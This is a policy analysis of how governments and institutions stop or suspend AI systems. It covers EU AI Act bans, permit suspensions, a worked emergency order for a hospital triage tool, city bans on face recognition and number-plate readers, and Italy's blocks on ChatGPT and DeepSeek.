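A prohibition mostly works through fear of a penalty. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the maximum fine for breaking the newest AI Act ban is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €700 million, while a small firm with a turnover of €2 million from a "nudification" app risks up to €140,000, which its owner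 might regard as a cost of doing business.

The European Commission has had separate powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate them, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is a small team for checking the claims of several large developers.

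California had a simpler way to restrict Cruise, a company that ran driverless taxis. On 24 October 2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Because Cruise needed those permits to operate, the department could act without waiting for a new law or defining a prohibited practice. The suspension did not affect competitors' permits.

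Suspending a permit also shifts the burden of delay to the company, which loses business every day the suspension lasts. Under a prohibition, the company may carry on while the authority finds the use and shows that it fits the definition. The drawback is that few AI services need a permit.

Permits and product rules also allow lighter measures. A Texas law on automated vehicles lets the state restrict an unsafe vehicle's operation instead of withdrawing its authorisation. When the federal safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in December 2023 over a steering feature, the company added more driver alerts through a software update, and every car stayed on the road. A drafter who skips such options has to explain why, as the Department of the Interior had to when it halted deepwater drilling.

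An authority with no suitable power may use a law written for another purpose, as the US government did when it used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026. This can work quickly, but the order's terms then reflect that law's purpose, which may fit the danger poorly.

### The evidence that triggers a stop

One option is to wait for a defined event. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Staff can recognise most of these when they happen. A breach of fundamental rights is harder to recognise because it is a legal conclusion, which a manager can hardly reach quickly.

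A trigger based on single events also misses harm that shows up only across many cases. If a triage tool sends slightly too many seriously ill patients to the slow queue, each case may look like bad luck. A limit on the error rate would catch this if somebody counts the errors and the sample is large enough to rule out chance.

The drafter also has to decide who judges the evidence. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. Perez objects that the provider writes those instructions and that deployers have no independent means of finding the risk. The Omnibus requires an original provider to disclose known failure modes to a company that takes over its role, for instance by substantially modifying the system, but not to a hospital that only uses the system.

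Korea gives more of this judgment to the state. The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. This avoids relying on the deployer, but because so many agencies can act, each may wait for another to do so.

People can dismiss even a clear warning if they have a familiar explanation for it. In 2014, staff at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas blamed high-pressure alarms on a long-standing drainage problem, and a gas leak killed four workers. An order should therefore name one person who must respond to the trigger and set a deadline for the response.

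### Exceptions and winding down installed use

Article 5's rule on live identification is a useful template for exceptions. Police may use live identification to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or look for suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. They may do so only in countries that have passed a law allowing it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

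Each emergency use leaves a record that somebody outside the police has examined. National authorities also send the Commission annual reports that include the number of decisions on requests. If that number keeps rising, exceptions may be becoming routine, which would be hard to detect if the order didn't require a count.

A wind-down period gives people time to find a substitute, but the harm continues while they look. The first eight EU prohibitions took effect six months after the Act entered into force, and the rule on intimate images took effect a little over four months after the Omnibus did. Makers of lawful image generators could use those four months to add safeguards, but the nudification apps got the same period. Vietnam's law gives existing systems twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance, but lets the authorities seek the suspension of any that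 they find could cause serious harm.

Stopping a system can be dangerous. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters responding to a fire in the locomotive shut off its engine, as railway instructions directed, which left nothing to supply air to the brakes. The train rolled into the town and the explosions killed 47 people. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it has stopped.

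An order against an AI agent needs similar rules, because payments and messages the agent has already sent will still go through after the model stops. Perez also wants hospitals, banks and utilities to have a duty to maintain a minimum service without AI, including enough staff and equipment to triage patients. None of the AI laws he surveyed imposes such a duty.

### Records, lifting conditions and expiry

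Investigators can't establish what went wrong with a system unless someone has preserved it as it was. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require companies to keep a stopped model's weights and operating data. Some orders require deletion instead. The Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face recognition models trained on pictures it had used without proper consent, and relied on a sworn statement that it had complied. An authority that wants both deletion and evidence could have an independent body take a sealed copy first.

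If the cause of the harm is known, the simplest lifting condition is a repair. American regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents, and let each aircraft fly again once its operator had modified the battery by an approved method, without waiting for the accident investigation to finish. A fault in an AI model is often spread across millions of parameters, so there may be no single part to replace. A performance test is therefore usually a better condition. The order should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, because otherwise the supplier and the authority will argue over it.

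Perez recommends that emergency orders expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are needed, and that they name who can certify that the system is fit to return. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the government five days to answer, while the order stays in force. But it sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for resuming. Article 5 has no expiry date either, though the EU must keep its list of prohibited practices under review, which led it to add one in 2026.

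If an order expires quickly, a company may wait it out. Requiring a published decision on the last day reduces that risk, as long as the order also specifies what happens if nobody decides.

### An order for a hospital triage tool

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI tool every day to rate how urgently each arriving patient needs a doctor. The supplier reports that it rates 2 per cent of urgent patients too low. The hospital's doctors check 100 urgent cases and find five such errors. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent, so the check can't show whether the supplier's figure is right. No one has measured how often nurses make the same mistake without the tool. The medical director could issue the following order.

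| Element | Terms |
|---|---|
| Activity | Staff may not use an AI rating, including one from a general chatbot, to decide how soon a patient sees a doctor. The triage tool keeps running in the background, where staff cannot see its ratings. |
| Persons bound | Everyone working in the emergency department, and the supplier through its contract. |
| Power | The medical director's authority over clinical procedures, and the contract's suspension clause. |
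| Evidence | Five errors in 100 urgent cases, against a reported rate of 2 per cent. |
| Exceptions | In a major incident, the senior doctor on duty may use the ratings for up to 12 hours and must tell the review panel within 24 hours of starting. If the panel objects, use stops at once. |
| Wind-down | Nurses immediately reassess everyone in the waiting room. For 72 hours a nurse rates each new patient before seeing the tool's rating, and the more urgent rating applies. The tool's ratings then disappear from view. |
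| Records | The hospital stores the software version, the data entered, both ratings, the waiting time and the outcome where the supplier cannot alter them. If the supplier updates the tool, the test starts again. |
| Lifting condition | Among 1,000 urgent patients, the tool rates no more than 28 too low, or at least 20 fewer than the nurses do. A panel of three doctors from another hospital judges each case without seeing either rating. |
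| Expiry | By day 90 the director publishes a decision to restore the tool, drop it, or renew the order once for 90 days with fresh reasons. If there is no decision, the 72-hour rule applies again until there is one. |

Switching the tool off completely would be simpler, but the hospital would then gather no evidence about it, and the suspension could become as hard to lift as Brazil's suspension of GM soy. Running the tool in the background produces that evidence without exposing patients to its errors. Under the rule for the first 72 hours, a patient is rated too low only if the nurse and the tool both make that mistake. Making the rule permanent would keep that protection, but it would also keep putting more people who could safely wait into the urgent queue, where they delay those who can't.

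The department sees 20 urgent patients a day, so it needs 50 days to reach 1,000. That leaves the panel 40 days to finish. A tool with a true miss rate of 2 per cent has about a 97 per cent chance of passing the first test, compared with about 3 per cent for a tool with a true miss rate of 4 per cent. With only 100 patients and a limit of three errors, the tool with the 4 per cent miss rate would pass about 43 per cent of the time.

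The comparison with nurses also guards against rejecting a tool that would make patients safer. If the nurses miss 7 per cent of urgent patients and the tool misses 4 per cent, the tool will probably fail the first test but pass the second, with about 30 fewer errors than the nurses.

The order could still fail if the department is short of nurses, because staff under pressure may start using a chatbot on their own phones. The director should check the rota before signing and ask staff about phone use during the test.

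The supplier's other customers can also keep using the system, because only a regulator can order all of them to stop. In the EU, the duty to suspend use under Article 26 may not help yet, because the Omnibus moved the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act requires deployers to report serious incidents to the provider before the authorities. Perez proposes that they tell both at the same time, and a hospital could voluntarily do the same with its test results.

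## Stopping public bodies: face recognition and number-plate readers

A government has more control over its own agencies than over anyone else who uses AI. It approves what they buy, sets their budgets and can discipline their staff, so it can take a system away from its police without proving it illegal or fighting the supplier in court. On 16 November 2026 San Diego's city council voted 7–0 to stop using automated number-plate readers. By noon the next day every police officer had lost access except two administrators who were winding the system down, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). PANA, an immigrant support group that campaigned against the cameras, republished the article from the San Diego Union-Tribune. By that Friday the supplier, Flock Safety, had disconnected its services.

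But police who lose a system still want its results, and they can ask officers in a nearby town to run searches for them. Police in at least two American cities that banned face recognition have done this.

### What San Francisco banned

In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using face recognition. The software compares an image of an unknown face, perhaps from a security camera, with a database of known faces and lists the closest matches. The ordinance makes it unlawful for a department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information obtained from it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny*. Without the part about information, the police could have sent their photos to somebody else to run the search and then used the results.

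The ban does not cover private firms. MIT Technology Review's *Why San Francisco's ban on face recognition is only the start* points out that most people are more likely to encounter face recognition in a shop or an apartment building than in a police investigation. The software can misidentify them there too. A shop can also pass a match on to the police, who do not break the ordinance if they did not ask for the match and record it in their annual surveillance report.

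The supervisors, who are San Francisco's city council, soon found that their ban was too broad. It stopped city employees from using smartphones that unlock with a face, according to Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019). In December 2019 the city therefore let departments own such devices if they cannot delete the feature and do not use it. The amended text refers to face recognition on city-issued software and devices, so a lawyer might argue that it does not cover searches on another agency's system. The police department has not made this argument and accepts that requesting such a search breaks the ban.

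San Francisco's police had little face recognition to give up when the city banned it. *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a survey of police face recognition, reports that they bought a system in 2010 that could search up to a million mugshots. TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition* reports that they ran a trial from 2013 to 2017. Techdirt describes a later contract that the department let lapse after 90 days, apparently in January 2019. Nobody can measure how far the ban reduced searches without a count from those years. Its main effect was probably to prevent searches that the police would have started making later. ACLU of Northern California's *The Fight Against Surveillance in San Francisco* credits the ban with stopping police from identifying protesters by their faces, as it says happened in New York. That is plausible, but the claim relies on what police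 did in another city.

### Asking the force next door

MacMillan (2024), a reporter at The Washington Post, used police documents to show how officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, got round their cities' bans. Austin's council had tried to prevent this with a 2020 resolution that also covered "information obtained" from face recognition and allowed exceptions only for imminent danger and with the city manager's approval. But the police in Leander, about 30 miles away, subscribed to Clearview AI, which searches billions of images taken from social media and other websites.

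Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander police at least six times to ask for face recognition searches. In at least seven other cases, Leander police supplied results, although it was not clear that anyone in Austin had asked. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives shared his name with one another. Clearview forbids customers to share their access, but he could copy the pictures into an email. At least two of the men he helped identify were awaiting trial when MacMillan wrote.

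San Francisco's police told the board of supervisors about five searches they had requested from outside agencies since the ban, none of which produced a match. A spokesman said the department had not authorised the requests, but would not say whether it had disciplined any officers. The city did not penalise the department. The department later admitted to six breaches and blamed two officers for most of them, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

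Austin's count of thirteen and San Francisco's count of five are minimums. Austin's comes largely from emails with one neighbouring force, so it would miss requests made by phone. San Francisco's comes from the department that broke the rule. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, told MacMillan that the police commonly sent flyers with suspects' photos to other forces, which might then run a search and reply. The spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". It would have been easy to do, since the director of a regional intelligence centre that serves the city's police told The Markup (*Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*, 2021) that his staff run a face search whenever they receive a request to identify someone.

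Even so, the known searches are few compared with those of a large force that has no ban. New York's police ran more than 22,000 between 2016 and 2019, according to Ban the Scan's campaign page *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. That is about 5,500 a year. New York has roughly nine times as many people as Austin, so at the same rate per person Austin's police would run about 600 searches a year. If all 13 known searches took place in a single year, leakage would be about 2 per cent. If MacMillan found only one search in ten, it would be about 22 per cent.

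This comparison is rough, because Austin's police might have searched much less often than New York's even without a ban. But emailing another force to ask for a search takes more effort than running one directly, and it leaves a record that a reporter can request. Austin's ban therefore probably prevented many more searches than it shifted to other forces.

### Gaps in the wording

Austin's officers broke their city's rule, but some other cities' rules would have allowed what they did. The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still use face recognition results from other agencies or businesses. Ricky Burgess, a councillor who voted for Pittsburgh's ordinance under protest, told his colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition." The ordinance exempts databases and software that another government body runs.

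Officials do not always agree on what their ban covers. The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, said her officers could use matches from outside agencies and businesses. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied that the law forbids officers to spend any staff time on face recognition, whoever runs the search. A sentence in the ordinance about third-party results would have settled this.

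Portland, Oregon, went further than the others by also banning face recognition in businesses open to the public. The ban stops most matches from shops before they are made, but it also stops shops from using the technology for purposes unrelated to the police.

A ban on face recognition also leaves out software that identifies people in other ways. Veritone sells police a tool called Track, which follows a person through video by body size, hair, clothing and accessories, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025). San Francisco's ordinance defines face recognition as identifying someone from their face, so its ban would probably not cover Track. The ordinance originally also required departments to get the supervisors' approval before using any new surveillance technology. In March 2024 voters weakened that requirement with Proposition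 E, which lets the police use a new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

### What governments did with the time

At the end of 2019 California suspended police use of face recognition on body cameras and other mobile devices for three years. According to Biometric Update's *Police and ICE facial biometrics system in San Diego shut down*, the law shut down a system that San Diego police had used for seven years, and none of the agencies involved seems to have kept statistics on how well it worked. Legislators therefore had little evidence of what the state would lose.

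The moratorium expired at the end of 2022, and in 2024 legislators were still considering a bill on police face recognition, A.B. 1814. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed it. According to Biometric Update, they wanted a full ban and thought the bill's safeguards were weaker than those some police departments had already accepted. They may have been right about the bill, but defeating weak rules after a moratorium has expired can leave a state with no rules. In four years, the sponsors of California's pause on chatbot toys could also have to choose between accepting weak rules and risking none.

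New Orleans police had used face recognition since at least 2018, according to Mills (2025) in *New Orleans Police Continue Using Facial Recognition Despite City Restrictions*. The city council voted unanimously to restrict it in December 2020. A 2022 ordinance then allowed searches for specific violent crimes, with trained examiners at a state facility overseeing them.

These rules were written for searches that the police ran themselves. From 2023, officers could install an app from Project NOLA, a nonprofit with a network of 200 cameras on private property. When a camera recognised someone on a wanted list, the app sent officers an alert with the person's location. In 2025, shortly before The Washington Post reported on the alerts, the police department said it would suspend them. San Francisco's wording would have dealt with this better, because an officer who installs such an app has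 asked for its results.

San Diego has now stopped two camera systems. In 2016 it agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors meant to help with traffic and parking. The police took more than a year to realise that about 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, and began using the footage in 2018. After protests about privacy, the whole system was off by late summer 2020. But in 2023 the council approved the Flock contract, so the first shutdown kept police cameras off the streetlights for only about three years.

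The city had better rules the second time because an ordinance gave the council a yearly review in which it could change or cancel its approval of any surveillance technology. The council used this review to end the Flock programme in November 2026, without having to pass a new law or wait for the contract to expire.

### Solved crimes and wrongful arrests

The police argue that these systems help them catch dangerous people. New Orleans officers used Project NOLA's alerts in dozens of arrests. The Marshall Project reports that they also used the technology after the 2025 New Year's attack, which killed 14 people, and after ten prisoners escaped from the city jail. Supporters say the network contributed to a sharp fall in crime. In San Diego, the streetlight cameras helped detectives investigate a deadly shooting at a restaurant. They also recorded a sheriff's deputy shooting a fleeing man,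 and prosecutors used the footage to convict the deputy.

This is reasonable evidence that the systems are useful, but it doesn't show how many of the crimes would have gone unsolved without them. Crime can also fall for other reasons. The San Diego examples depended on ordinary video, so they support keeping cameras more than searching the footage with AI. A police force could make a stronger case by comparing how often it solves similar crimes with and without the software. San Diego's agencies had seven years to do that with their mobile system.

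The critics' best evidence against face recognition is that police have arrested people for crimes they did not commit. MacMillan counted at least seven such people, six of them Black, from lawsuits they filed after prosecutors dropped the charges. By April 2026 the ACLU's count had passed a dozen, according to Ban the Scan. A federal study in 2019 found that the software was less accurate for people of colour.

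Large databases make such mistakes more likely. Suppose a program wrongly matches one stranger in every 100,000, and police use it to search a million mugshots. It will produce about ten false matches, and it will find the culprit only if his picture is in the database. If it isn't, all the matches will be innocent people who look something like him. An officer then has to choose among them, and a witness who sees the chosen photo may well agree that it shows the culprit.

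The dozen wrongful arrests are few compared with the 22,000 searches in New York alone, but the dozen includes only people who learned what had happened and could make their cases public. In Miami, police wrote in arrest reports only that they had identified protesters by "investigative means", and the protesters' lawyers learned about the face searches from journalists. Because police often conceal both searches and mistakes, nobody can calculate a reliable error rate.

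The wrongful arrests make a clear case for telling defendants about a search and for requiring independent evidence before an arrest. They don't by themselves justify a total ban, because those two rules might prevent most such arrests. Supporters of a ban have a better argument from New Orleans, where the city set narrower rules and the police found a way to receive matches without following the procedure. But officers in Austin and San Francisco broke complete bans, so a ban needs enforcement too.

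### Milwaukee's unfinished cases

In 2025 Milwaukee's police considered giving private software companies 2.5 million jail booking photos in exchange for search licences worth $24,000. In February 2026 the department halted its use of face recognition. But in September, prosecutors in Milwaukee County were still pursuing cases in which police had used it (Blake, 2026, *Despite MPD ban, facial recognition technology is still present*). It was also unclear whether the police had always told defendants and their lawyers about the searches.

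Stopping new searches does not help people who are already being prosecuted because of an earlier one. To help them, a city would have to find the open cases that began with a match and tell the defence. That may be difficult if officers did not record their searches.

San Diego's police will keep any number-plate data they had already saved as evidence, and the city is working with Flock to delete the rest. Deletion protects drivers from future misuse, but it might also destroy records that could help a defendant or show who had misused the system. A sealed copy would preserve that evidence, as it would for a deleted AI model, though some residents would object to anyone keeping a record of their movements.

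### Number-plate readers in 2026

A number-plate reader photographs passing vehicles and stores each plate with the time and place, so police can look up where a car has been. The readers make mistakes. In 2009 San Francisco police held a driver at gunpoint after one wrongly flagged her car as stolen, and the city later paid her $495,000. But the disputes over Flock in 2026 were mostly about who could search the data and why. Some opponents feared that immigration authorities could obtain it, and two cities also had trouble with their own police.

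In August the police chief of New Bedford, Massachusetts, suspended the city's Flock cameras after an officer was accused of using them to track her former partner (Barnes 2026, *New Bedford City Council wants Flock cameras taken down*). In September the council passed a temporary ordinance to keep them off. Its sponsor wanted new rules within months rather than a permanent ban (Lennon 2026, *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*).

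The mayor, Jon Mitchell, vetoed the ordinance and proposed his own rules, which he said could become "the national model" (Bianchi (2026), in *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance*). In late November the council overrode him by 8 votes to 3 (Focal News (2026), in *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras*). By then the cameras had been off for three months. The contract had ended on 12 November, after the city gave Flock notice in October (Bianchi (2026), in *New Bedford confirms it won’t renew Flock license-plate reader contract*). The vote therefore took nothing more from the police, but it makes it harder for the mayor to bring Flock back before the council agrees on rules.

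San Diego's council changed its mind within five months. In June a majority voted to keep using Flock's number-plate readers. In September the local ACLU foundation sued the city, and in October Stephen Whitburn, a council member who had supported the readers, turned against them because residents feared that immigration officers were using them. On 12 November news broke that the police had allegedly used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a copy of a report by the broadcaster KPBS, describes how the readers then lost their remaining support on the council.

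Raul Campillo, another former supporter on the council, asked for an audit and a suspension until the police could show better safeguards. That would have been a moratorium with a condition for lifting it, but four days later the council ended the programme. The mayor, Todd Gloria, had said in October that limits on the readers would make "life easier for criminals". He now promised not to use his veto, because the public had lost trust in the system. The company that supplied the cameras agreed to remove them for free, so ending the programme cost the city little.

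In Providence, Rhode Island, which has 60 Flock cameras, the council gave final approval on 3 December to a ban on number-plate readers on city property. Mayor Brett Smiley immediately promised to veto it, according to Focal News' *Providence City Council Bans Flock Cameras* (2026). The ban's future depends on whether he does and, if so, whether the council can override him.

Better software would not answer most of these objections, because a more accurate reader would also make it easier for an officer to follow a former partner. A city that wanted to lift such a stop would need evidence about access to the data, such as an outside audit of every search and the reason for it. The stop also has a gap like Austin's, because a neighbouring force with its own readers can still record San Diego's drivers when they leave the city and share those records.

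### The federal moratorium bill

Local councils cannot close that gap alone. Kade Crockford, of the ACLU of Massachusetts, told The Markup that a federal restriction or ban would work best. On 25 September 2026, five Democrats in Congress reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which would prohibit federal agencies from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). An agency could use such a system only if Congress explicitly authorised it (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026).

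In effect, the moratorium would end only if Congress voted to authorise the technology, whatever the evidence about accuracy or misuse. If Congress did nothing, the moratorium would work much like a ban. Under California's law, by contrast, police regained the technology because legislators did nothing.

According to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026), the bill would also withhold some federal grants from states that do not pass similar bans. This could restrict police forces like Leander's, over which Austin's city council has no authority. It would be most effective in states that rely heavily on the grants, much as the National Institutes of Health had most power over biologists who could not replace its funding. A state that valued face recognition more than the grants could refuse to pass a ban, and its police could continue to run searches for neighbouring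 forces.

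## Blocking AI services run from abroad

San Diego's police lost their number-plate readers within a day because the city employs the police. A government has no such control over a foreign chatbot company, and critics of national moratoria argue that this makes trying to stop the chatbot pointless. If the company has no staff or assets in the country, the authorities can't arrest anyone or seize anything. Users can disguise their location and keep using the service. Local companies that obey the order lose a tool that their foreign competitors keep, so the moratorium puts the country at a disadvantage and gives it little protection.

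This offshore objection describes Clearview AI's dealings with European regulators very well, but it poorly describes Italy's confrontation with ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, which wanted to keep doing business in Europe.

### Fines that nobody could collect

Clearview copied people's pictures from the web into its face search database without asking their permission. When the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against it in October 2025, the company claimed to have more than 60 billion pictures. Many show Europeans, and regulators in several countries decided that collecting them broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. The French, Greek, Italian and Dutch regulators fined the company about €100 million in total. By April 2025 it had paid none of this, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines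 and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian journalists.

The Greek regulator tried to deliver its €20 million fine through the consulate in New York, where Clearview lists its legal address. In September 2024 consular staff reported that nobody from the company had come to receive the document. Italy's attempt got no reply either, and its state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. Even if the document had been delivered, Greece probably could not have collected the money, because no treaty between the United States and countries like Greece provides for collecting such fines. A Greek official told Solomon that the regulator chose the maximum penalty to "name and shame" the company and did not expect payment.

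Clearview says the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, also said it could not delete French residents' data because a public photo does not show who is French. If he was right, Clearview would have to give up a large part of its database to obey a European deletion order, which a company is unlikely to do to avoid fines it can ignore.

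Regulators and campaigners have therefore turned to people they might be able to reach. The Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that they could face heavy penalties for using Clearview. Its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, also announced an investigation into whether Clearview's managers are personally liable, as PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* reports. The Austrian complaint relies on criminal law, so managers could go to prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. The complaint could set a precedent if prosecutors accept it, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Clearview had appealed against a European fine only in Britain, where by then it had lost a ruling on jurisdiction and the case was due to return to a lower tribunal.

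The European orders may still have had some effect. Solomon found that people in the EU could apparently reach Clearview's search tool only by disguising their location, which few police forces would do openly. But Clearview's American customers can still search for European faces. A government can keep a foreign tool away from its own police and still be unable to stop the supplier from collecting data about its residents.

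### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and some credit card details, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority. Ten days later, the authority's president issued an emergency order that temporarily restricted OpenAI's use of personal data from people in Italy. He was also concerned that OpenAI had not properly told people it was training its models on their data, seemed to have no legal basis for doing so, and did not check whether users were old enough.

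Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing* (2023) explains that the order halted the processing of personal data but did not prohibit ChatGPT itself. A chatbot can hardly serve people without processing data about them, so the order had the same effect as a ban. OpenAI withdrew the service immediately, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

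OpenAI had good reasons to cooperate. It was planning a European business, so it could not treat the Garante as Clearview had treated the Greek consulate. It risked a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its annual turnover. It had started selling ChatGPT subscriptions that February, and it had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the order, according to the company's account in a later judgment of Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026).

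On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions and promised to lift the order if OpenAI met the most urgent ones by the end of the month (Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) gives the public version). ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The table shows the main conditions and what OpenAI did about them.

| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it uses personal data for training | 30 April | Published a new privacy policy |
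| Let people object to this use | 30 April | Gave Europeans a form for objecting, and let users keep their chats out of training |
| Let people correct false statements about them, or delete the data if correction is impossible | 30 April | Offered deletion and said it was still researching correction |
| Keep out users who say they are under 18 | 30 April | Kept out under-13s, but admitted older children who said a parent had agreed |
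| Plan and introduce proper age checks | 31 May for the plan, 30 September for the checks | Suggested several methods in May and chose an outside company in September |
| Run a national information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed newspaper advertisements and an interview without agreeing them first |

Some of the changes also reached users outside Europe, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante let the service return although OpenAI had only partly met some conditions, and it had more trouble with the conditions due later. It told OpenAI that the information campaign fell below expectations, and when it fined the company €15 million in November 2024, its complaints included the campaign and the lack of age checks. A regulator has the most influence while the service is off, so the changes it cares about most should be due before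 the service returns.

OpenAI challenged the fine, and the Court of Rome annulled it on 18 March 2026. When a company has an establishment in the EU, the regulator in that country normally leads any cross-border case. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's subsidiary in February 2024, so the judge held that the Garante should have handed over its unfinished case then. She did not need to decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, and Irish officials may still do so, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counted one fine and "zero survivors" across the continent.

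The temporary order therefore led to changes within a month, but Italy has collected none of the fine. ADVANT Nctm points out that the judgment still allows regulators in other countries to take urgent measures in exceptional cases, so a similar emergency stop may still be possible. Unlike in the Clearview case, Italy could have collected the fine if it had won, because OpenAI had to provide a financial guarantee for the full €15 million during the case.

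### What the block cost Italian programmers

Programmers were among the people most likely to miss ChatGPT, and many leave a public record of their work on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, by the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), compared about 1,800 Italian users with 6,400 in Austria and France. It reported that Italian output fell by around 50 per cent for two working days and then recovered.

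That figure covered only software releases by users who had listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4 per cent of these users published a release on an average day, and the block reduced that by roughly 1.2 percentage points. There was no clear fall in the paper's broader measures of their work, or in the work of other users.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a larger study, then replaced the earlier paper. It covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. It compares Monday to Thursday in the week before the block with the same days in the week after, and attributes to the block only the part of any change that did not also occur in the other countries.

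The larger study found no clear change in overall output. Users did some productive work on about 23 per cent of days, and the margin of error allows for a fall to about 22 per cent but not much lower. In the first two working days after the block, users with newer accounts became about 10 per cent more likely to be active, and project owners accepted more of their code. Users with older accounts resolved fewer bugs and other issues. ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down with its mistakes, or simply distracting them.

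Another study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7 per cent in the first week. The two studies may disagree because Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether people worked on a given day, which would miss people who worked but got less done. But their results were similar when they also counted the amount of work, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

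Both estimates are far below 50 per cent, but they come from the loss of one four-month-old product. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also uses OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout. A long block on every coding assistant would probably do much more economic damage, especially once companies had organised their work around these tools. The Italian evidence therefore weakens the claim that any block does serious economic damage, but it is little help in predicting the effects of a broad moratorium.

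### How many people got round it

Some Italians evidently tried to keep using ChatGPT. On the first working day of the block, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, were 52 points above the level Kreitmeir and Raschky expected from the pattern in other EU countries. Over the week they averaged 21 points above it. The points come from an index that Google scales separately for each country, so they do not measure the share of Italians who looked for a VPN. Use of the anonymity network Tor also rose by about a tenth, but only for one type of connection.

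These figures show that the block sent an unusual number of people looking for a way round it, but they don't measure leakage. Some people who search for a VPN give up, others already have one, and people use Tor for many other purposes.

Many employers forbid circumvention tools on work devices, so people using ChatGPT privately probably evaded the block more often than companies did. This supports the complaint that blocking falls more heavily on law-abiding businesses. A block may therefore achieve more for a regulator worried mainly about companies' use of a tool than for one worried about teenagers using it at home.

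### DeepSeek's partial obedience

In January 2025 the Garante questioned the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data at once, according to Garante Privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, describes the order as definitive, unlike the temporary one against OpenAI.

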